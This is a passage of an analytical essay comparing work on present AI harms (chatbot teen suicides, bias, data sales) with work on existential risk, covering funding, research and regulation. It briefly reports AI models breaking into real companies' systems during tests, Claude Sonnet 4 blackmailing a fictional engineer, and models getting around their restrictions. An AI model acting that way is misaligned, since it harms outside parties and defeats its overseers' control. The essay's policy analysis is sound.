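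The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The lawsuits evidently contributed, but the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, described significant revenue struggles. A family that comes forward now would be claiming against a bankrupt company, though Garcia's lawsuit also named Google and the founders.

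The bankruptcy then created a new danger for the same children. The company wanted to sell its users' chat histories along with the platform. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, the histories came from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million opening bid placed no privacy limits on the buyer, a firm formed only the day before. That firm won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. A court is due to consider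 the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Any remedy came too late for Sewell Setzer, but much of what Garcia asked Congress for would work before anyone is hurt: age checks, safety testing and procedures for users in crisis. Gebru and colleagues had warned in March 2023 that describing AI systems as if they were human deceives people into thinking a sentient being is behind the text and lures them into trusting it. So the case for putting present harms first is also an argument for preparing early, though for a more ordinary danger than that phrase usually suggests.

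### How unlikely a danger must be before people can ignore it

Critics also doubt that anyone can forecast future AI well enough to plan around it. Hanna and Bender dismissed many AI publications as "junk science" that nobody else can reproduce and whose tests do not measure what they are supposed to. One of their examples was OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, which outsiders could not check. That example is now out of date, because OpenAI's long-running model disproved a geometry conjecture in 2026 and could not have copied the answer from its training data, since nobody had found it. Their complaint about secrecy still applies, as METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its published assessment.

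Loi and colleagues are more concerned with the probabilities. Tossing a coin many times shows how often it lands heads, but a survey on when human-level AI will arrive collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. Putting those judgements into a formula can make guesses look like measurements.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main arguments behind the forecasts, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI systems will tend to seek it, possibly until people have lost control of their future. Thorstad agrees that power is useful. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, he argues, someone has to show that AI systems would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered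 humanity. He examined a leading informal argument for this and a leading mathematical one, and found that neither showed it.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and explained why that would be wrong. Its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, as Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in Anthropic's agent tests showed. But blackmailing a fictional engineer is very different from taking over the world, and Thorstad is right that the claim that AI would go that far needs a separate argument.

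In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of actual risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied that *Nature* had overlooked a basic rule of safety, which is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

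Price borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack could kill someone. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In each case, the worse mistake determines who has to prove what. Price argues that if the danger is that everyone could die, the burden of proof falls on people who want to set it aside, even if they are experts.

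Price used commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day, and if about three a year end in a serious accident, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over a million times higher. Even if Hubinger has overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk is still about a thousand times the limit.

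Price does not think rough estimates are a reason to ignore a risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Nobody had run large trials to establish either figure, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

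This is a convincing reply to *Nature*. If forecasts are unreliable, people should be unsure how large the danger is, not treat it as negligible. But as Price acknowledges, the *Challenger* engineers had an advantage over people who warn about AI. They had designed the part they expected to fail and could explain that cold weather would make it fail. Price's rule also identifies only which dangers deserve attention, not whether any available work would reduce them.

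### Who gains from talk of extinction

The *Nature* editorial also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. An executive who warns that a product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because profits are safe if it never happens and no longer matter if it does. By contrast, a rule against chatbots that manipulate users' emotions would cost companies money this year.

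*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a test of sincerity for the industry leaders who had signed the statement on extinction that May. If they believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. None of the leading companies has done so. An executive might reply that a company acting alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and the calls for a slowdown are some evidence of real concern, but they are much smaller sacrifices than a shutdown would be.

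Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people giving a warning unless those attacks bear on the warning's credibility. A financial motive does bear on credibility when the only person giving the warning is a chief executive with shares to sell. It matters much less when the warning comes from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor whom Price names as a leading voice of concern, and not at all when anyone can check the argument.

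The point about blame is harder to answer. Gebru and colleagues objected to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes the machine look like the culprit. They wrote that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The court in Garcia's case took a compatible view when it treated the app as a product with a designer. But this principle doesn't rule out work on future risks. A company can be just as responsible for a dangerous AI agent as for a harmful chatbot, and people who fear catastrophe have good reason to want that responsibility written into law before one happens.

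### A comparison with invented numbers

Some of these arguments can be put into a small calculation. Imagine two programmes that cost the same. One reduces a present harm affecting a million people by 5%, so it spares 50,000 of them. The other works on a future harm that has a 1% chance of happening and would affect a billion people. Its expected benefit is:

people spared = people at risk × chance of the harm × share of the risk removed × chance of addressing the right problem

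| Programme | Calculation | People spared |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | 1 million × 5% | 50,000 |
| Future harm, hopeful assumptions | 1 billion × 1% × 1/100 × 50% | 50,000 in expectation |
| Future harm, cautious assumptions | 1 billion × 1% × 1/1,000 × 10% | 1,000 in expectation |

The two programmes do equal good on the hopeful assumptions, but the present programme does fifty times as much on the cautious ones. The chance of the harm matters just as much. If it is 10%, the hopeful row rises to 500,000, and if it is one in a million, the row falls to 5. Which programme does more good therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The 5% is invented too, but the people running the present programme could check that figure after a few years and stop if the programme was not working.

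The table also treats every harm as equally bad. If both programmes prevent the same number of harms, the second is clearly better when it prevents deaths and the first prevents unfair loan refusals. That advantage disappears if the first programme prevents the deaths of children.

The phrase "in expectation" also hides how unlikely the second programme is to help. Even on the hopeful assumptions, it has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of making a difference (1% × 1/100 × 50%). It would spare a billion people if it succeeded and nobody otherwise. This resembles the objection called Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand almost anything by claiming that a big enough disaster would otherwise follow. Price considers the objection beside the point for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But a programme's chance of helping can be tiny even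 when the danger is likely. The same is true of much ordinary safety work. A single aircraft inspector will probably never prevent a crash, but inspectors as a group do. It makes more sense to ask whether a whole field of research is reducing the risk than whether one project is.

Learning more about the unknown quantities would be valuable in itself. The think tank Brookings published a middle position: policymakers and researchers should devote most of their effort to more urgent risks, but policymakers must still understand the existential threat. That division is sensible on the cautious assumptions, but it would leave too little for prevention on the hopeful ones, which include a 10% chance of disaster.

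The two programmes may also overlap. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law requiring companies to test chatbots before release could protect teenagers now and give regulators experience they will need for more dangerous systems. If so, the first row of the table would be too low.

### Whether early preparation needs longtermism

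Gebru and colleagues called longtermism, with the weight it gives to future lives, a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI. Loi and colleagues explain that critics find longtermism so hard to argue with because, if the future may contain an almost unlimited number of people, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs anything anyone could do for people today.

The comparison above does not use that reasoning, because a billion people is a fraction of those already alive. If the future harm is extinction, and a longtermist counts a trillion people who would otherwise have lived, the expected benefit under the cautious assumptions rises from 1,000 people to a million, twenty times that of the present programme. Someone with good evidence that the work is effective doesn't need longtermism to justify it. Longtermism therefore matters most when the work looks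 unpromising, which is also when a critic has the most reason to be suspicious of longtermism.

Forecasts that dangerous AI could arrive soon further weaken the link between AI safety and longtermism, because they concern people already alive. A critic who rejects longtermism completely still has to answer them. Even if the danger is fifty years away, ordinary concern for today's children is enough reason to take it seriously.

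Thorstad argues that doubts about existential risk from AI also weaken the case for longtermism, because many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. Such doubts would make work on poverty, global health, climate change and AI's immediate harms relatively more attractive.

There is some evidence that arguments about AI and extinction are mostly not about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find the points on which each disagreement rested. In disagreements about existential risk, 40.1% of those points were about cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts, and only 11.1% were about values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human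 extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagree about the danger, not about spending. Some of the dispute over priorities is clearly about values, since Loi and colleagues' objection to trading rights against numbers would still apply if everyone agreed on every forecast.

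### What is still speculative after 2026

People who want present harms to come first often call future risks speculative. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* described existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". "Speculative" can mean that a harm has never happened, that nobody can show how it would happen, or that nobody knows how big it would be, and a danger can be speculative in one of these senses but not another.

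*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

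An AI system can exceed its authority and get into a stranger's computers, and this is no longer speculative in any sense of the word. Extinction and a permanent loss of control are still forecasts. The incidents do not refute Thorstad, because Anthropic's account describes carelessness in pursuing an assigned task, not a desire for power. But they do suggest that an AI system could cause serious damage without wanting power, a possibility his objection does not cover. They also support what Gebru and colleagues said about blame. People designed the tests and connected the models to the internet, which is easy to forget when a headline describes an AI "breakout".

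Criminals' use of AI is even more clearly a present harm. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI is suspected in many of the Japanese cases, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed count.

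The British centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen. This supports putting present harms first, since an organisation that had protected itself against ordinary hackers would have been mostly safe from these attacks too, without needing a theory of advanced AI.

The rise in attacks also shows a weakness in the case for putting present harms first. A harm counts as present only once it has started, and by then it is late to begin a slow defence such as replacing a hospital's old computer systems.

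However, one correct forecast doesn't show that the others are right. Criminals were breaking into computers long before they had AI, so it was easy to predict that they would use AI to do more of it. No similar record supports a forecast of human extinction.

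## Whether work on future risks takes away from work on present harms

Ethan Mollick complained in November 2026 that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention", though he also told Mills that people should obviously worry about an AI apocalypse. He worried about a thousand other things that he expected to happen anyway. His main example was work. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help their employees instead of replacing them, and he feared that a panic about extinction would make it impossible to talk about anything else.

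This is a version of the distraction hypothesis. If it is true, preparing early has a larger downside than it seems to, because it leaves less help for people who are already being harmed. Mollick gave an impression of the debate and did not measure the effect. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to decide whether the resource that might be running short is public concern, media and political attention, money and staff, or legislative time. Some of these are scarcer than others. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a newspaper has only one front page, and a researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend the same year on another. Findings about public concern are therefore weak evidence about budgets.

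### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

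Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short lead text. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated different outcomes for capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. They used a scale of 1 to 5, and in the third study also a scale of 1 to 10. In the second and third studies, they also rated likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened), both from 1 to 10.

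The headlines about catastrophe did change people's minds about catastrophe. On the five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. This is what happened to those ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
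|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, we would expect three or four of the 69 tests to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After the adjustment, the only clear result in the table is the small rise in the first study, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause.

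Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study favours the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter slightly less, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category, found no such fall. Chance is probably the best explanation for the second study's result, though a smaller effect is still possible.

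Participants were also more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. In the third study, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

These experiments, run in 2024, measured people's opinions after they read a few headlines. They cannot show what effect months of warnings from AI companies' own staff have had since. The rating scales also let people give every danger a high score, whereas a minister who has room for only one bill must choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

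In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

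Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand rules against AI's gravest risks, so this result did not help their cause. If messages about extinction are so much less compelling than messages about jobs and children, extinction is unlikely to have displaced those subjects in most people's minds. But a subject can get heavy news coverage without moving anyone to act, and the test measured only which messages people found compelling.

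Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. The timing does not prove that the reports caused the rise. If they did, a present harm drew attention to AI regulation in general, which may have helped people who worry about future risks.

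### News coverage and political attention

Critics usually have more in mind than private worries. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt their argument step by step. According to the critics, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
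- It helps companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws for AI that does not exist yet.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk was the cause, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than talk of existential risk, and would also explain why more people became afraid. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have been prominent in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down risks.

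The point about causes is persuasive, but the evidence that attention to present harms held up is thinner. Much of it comes from a 2023 review by Grunewald, who used indirect signs such as Google searches and grants to AI ethics organisations. These signs suggested that interest in present harms had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose. The review is useful, but it covers only the first months of the public fight and can't show whether interest would have grown faster without the competition. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, so at least one of the paper's writers has a stake in the answer.

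Institutions can neglect a subject even when nobody has stopped caring about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, for instance, emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this as natural for an international meeting, since climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That is a fair defence of one summit, but it would be much weaker if officials had no other meeting of equal rank at which to discuss AI's other harms.

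Advocates are now paying for coverage too. In October, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding reporting on AI. The effect will depend on what the reporters choose to cover. A journalist on such a grant could spend a year on superintelligence or on chatbots and teenagers, and either would add to the total reporting on AI.

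### Money

Work on future risks takes money from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. The two kinds of work appear to have different main donors. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative, as announced in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its first pooled grants, worth more than $18 million, went towards democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

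Individual safety organisations have raised sums of a similar size. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received commitments of over $30 million during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Another, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). FAR.AI's main funders include Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, neither of which belongs to Humanity AI.

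These figures don't give a total budget for either side. Coefficient Giving gave away about $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds safety work, could not establish how much of the unpublished part went to AI safety. Humanity AI's foundations also differ in what they count as AI work. The figures do show that funders made large new commitments to people affected by AI after two years of prominent warnings about extinction, which a strong version of the distraction hypothesis would not have predicted.

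Funding for both sides is also small compared with investment in the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about 0.3% of that. Anyone seeking more money to protect people from AI could look to the industry before looking to the other camp.

The balance of funding between future risks and present harms may soon change. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations, and Stan links the next wave of safety funding to the same kind of event. If most of that money goes to future risks, work on present harms could keep all its current funding but receive a much smaller share of the total. It could still lose staff, because a well-funded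 field can offer better salaries.

Grant rules can also favour one kind of work unintentionally. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder who counts publications will therefore tend to prefer computational work to research on, for example, how chatbots affect vulnerable users. Past programmes from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute mainly supported technical alignment research.

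### Researchers and their papers

Published research gives a longer record than grants do. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. It defined safety narrowly, as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
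|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in number, but ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of the total rose slightly. At the machine-learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Those conferences accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers that year. Silva and Oduro describe safety as "overshadowing" ethics, which is a reasonable description of how prominent each field is, but the counts show no overall decline in ethics research.

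The growth of safety research has done little for some of the people AI already harms. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The number of ethics papers focused on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, roughly in step with ethics research as a whole, so safety research did not visibly displace this work.

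They also found that 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability (the study of how models work inside), alignment training or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The true amount of such work is probably higher, since safety researchers often publish on company websites and blogs. Still, much of the safety research the conferences accept concerns models that people use today rather than the distant future.

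It is harder to say whether the fields compete for the same people. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stayed within one camp, which suggests two separate workforces. But among the 4,564 authors in their collection with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Keyword matching is a loose test, and a paper on "robust fairness" might match both. Even so, many of these people could probably work on either subject, and a large rise in safety salaries might draw some of them away from present harms. Testing that would require following individual careers rather than counting papers.

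### Legislative time

Legislatures have a fixed number of sitting days and limited staff who understand AI, so work on future risks and work on present harms are likely to compete there. But the examples that Swoboda and colleagues collected suggest that attention to future risks has not displaced work on present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more severe risks. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

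These cases refute the claim that politicians who hear about extinction stop making rules about anything else. They are weaker evidence that work on extinction risk displaced nothing. Legislators and their staff spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and a list of signed laws leaves out any bill that nobody had time to draft. The cases are also a few years old and come from one country. A better test would compare how legislatures spent their time before and after a surge of warnings, and check whether the time spent on future risks came from other AI bills or from unrelated subjects such as transport.

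### Measures that serve both aims

Competition for time matters less if one law can address both present and future harms. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that it often can. The three law professors want oversight at every major stage of an AI system's life, including design, training, deployment and any further training after release, which they think both kinds of harm require. For example, if a law required companies to red-team their models before release, the testing could uncover toxic answers and show how easily people can manipulate a model or get dangerous information out of it.

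Tokson and colleagues argue that work on present harms and work on future risks could help each other politically. Laws against present harms would give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe could bring votes and money from people who don't usually think about discrimination or privacy. Tokson and colleagues expect infighting between the two camps to do more damage than attention to either kind of harm.

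This claim is plausible, but it rests on examples instead of measurements, and work that shares a name can require different skills. For example, a team that tests a model for racist answers needs different skills from a team that tests it for help with biological weapons. If a company can afford only one of these teams, a general duty to red-team doesn't determine which it should choose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers share an interest in auditing, transparency and better governance. But none of the 59 papers they classed as building real bridges between the fields dealt with technical robustness, compared with about a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field.

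People can also support the same measure without agreeing on why. *Bridging the gap* calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a phrase the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined with judges in mind. Stix and Maas wanted the two AI camps to make such agreements on selected policies while keeping their separate outlooks. One person might back a law protecting public debate from AI-generated lies because false stories hurt people now, and another might back it because a society that cannot agree on facts will handle a future emergency badly.

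Stix and Maas also point out that such agreements can be brittle, that they may be only a stopgap, and that wording everyone accepts can be too vague to guide action. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations, will be a test case. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, and it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Almost anybody can support that, but agreement will be harder when members have to choose between a bill that makes AI safer and one that makes it fairer.

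### How mandatory incident reporting could work

Incident reporting is a good candidate for a shared measure, because both camps complain that companies hold the evidence. A simple version would have four steps:

1. The law defines a serious incident, such as a death, a major injury or an AI system gaining access to computers without permission.
2. The company reports each one to a regulator within a fixed number of days and keeps the records.
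3. The regulator compares reports from different companies and looks for common causes.
4. It warns other developers, and orders changes where the law allows.

Reports to a regulator would help with present harms in cases like that of Sewell Setzer, whose mother could not get his last messages from the company. A regulator with a duty to collect such records could have asked for them at once and checked whether other families had reported something similar. The same office would receive reports relevant to future risks, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that got around their restrictions. At present, the companies largely decide what to disclose to the public.

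Pooling the reports matters because a single company may see too few incidents to recognise a pattern. Suppose five companies use a similar design with the same hidden fault, and each has a 20% chance of a visible incident in a given year. A company that learns only from its own experience has a 20% chance of finding out that year. If the chances are independent and the companies share their reports, the chance that all five find out is:

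1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The advantage shrinks if companies hide incidents or describe them too vaguely to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office among the steps that may improve knowledge of how to make society more resilient. That seems reasonable if the office has enough staff to read the reports.

The definition in the first step will determine whom the law helps, because discrimination rarely looks like an incident. If a hiring program invites 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women to interview, five women in every hundred lose a chance they should have had, but nobody can tell which five. Each rejection looks ordinary, so the company would have nothing to report. Finding this harm requires regular audits of the program's decisions as a whole.

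People who worry about future risks would want companies to report near misses, including harmless failures during tests, because waiting for a death could mean acting too late. Campaigners on present harms might care more about letting victims file reports themselves. A single law could cover near misses, victims' reports and audits. If legislators leave out the audits to save money, the law will do little for people facing discrimination, even though both camps agreed to it.

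### Rules based on training compute

Some measures help one side and leave the other almost where it was. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a model learns. Regulators like it as a trigger for safety rules because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because more compute has usually meant a more capable model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

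training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are those in its training text. Suppose a law applies only above 10²⁵ operations. Here is how it would treat three invented systems:

| System | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Companion chatbot | 8 billion | 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | No |
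| Reoffending score | A short statistical formula | None | Negligible | No |

The chatbot could seriously harm a lonely teenager, but the law would not apply to it unless it used about a hundred times more training compute. The reoffending score would never come close to that threshold. Swoboda and colleagues recount that one of Newsom's objections when he vetoed the California bill was that it focused on major models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive.

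Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a limit low enough to cover the reoffending score would also cover almost every spreadsheet. A better answer is to add a second rule based on what people use a system for. Any program that helps decide on jobs, loans or prison sentences would have to pass certain checks, whatever its size. The two rules can coexist, and supporters of one have no reason in principle to oppose the other.

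The two kinds of work would still compete for inspectors. In a hypothetical agency with 100 inspectors, a full review of a frontier model takes ten inspectors a year, and a review of a hiring or lending program takes one inspector six months. If the agency reviews six frontier models in a year, it has 40 inspectors left, enough to review 80 smaller programs. Each additional frontier review means 20 fewer of those. The distraction hypothesis predicts this tradeoff, which good drafting cannot remove but a larger budget can, if the legislature approves one.

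### Open models

The conflict is sharper over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million in September for community-led projects and said that, among projects using AI models, it would give priority to those using open ones. Schools or unions that run a model themselves do not depend on a large company's prices and rules, and outside researchers can examine the model for bias.

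Safety researchers mostly study open models as a source of misuse, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Developers cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards. Tokson and colleagues say laws against present harms might discourage open-source development, which is harder to regulate, and they list this as an advantage. A foundation trying to give communities more control over AI would probably consider it a loss.

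Governments could limit the damage by restricting only open models that fail tests for specific dangerous abilities. A school that wants a mathematics tutor does not need a model that can break into a company's network, so the restriction would barely affect it at first. But general ability and dangerous ability often improve together. If the models good enough for ordinary work also start to fail the tests, the school will have to rent its tutor from a large company. A restriction meant to make a severe attack less likely will then also have made a few companies more powerful.

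## How AI companies divide their effort

Most of the people who can change a frontier model before its release work for the company that built it. They choose which dangers to test for, how much computing power safety research gets and whether a bad test result delays a release. AI companies have published a lot about their priorities, but these affect a model only once managers turn them into rules or assign staff or computing power to them.

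### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic planned for three scenarios, which differed in how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Present harms play a different role in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are already nearly enough, so a catastrophe caused by a safety failure is very unlikely. The main dangers are extensions of today's problems: toxic output, deliberate misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts of power between countries. Anthropic expected its research to reduce some near-term harms in this scenario, and said it might shift to helping policymakers with the structural risks.

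In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic aimed its research mainly at this scenario because extra work would make the most difference there.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system far more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world's institutions to stop anyone from building such a system. Anthropic thought the signs of this scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so it intended to act as if the scenario might be true until it had enough evidence against it.

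Present harms are therefore the main concern only if the future danger turns out to be small. In the other two scenarios, work that Anthropic does for another reason also helps reduce them. For example, Anthropic counted removing bias from models as alignment research, so a method developed for stronger systems might also reduce bias against someone applying for a job today.

This is a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, and it resembles Cotton-Barratt's advice to put effort where a little more achieves the most. But Anthropic did not publish how many researchers or how much computing power each scenario would get, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed its plan. It did announce two intentions that outsiders could check: to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate the models'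 capabilities and safety.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

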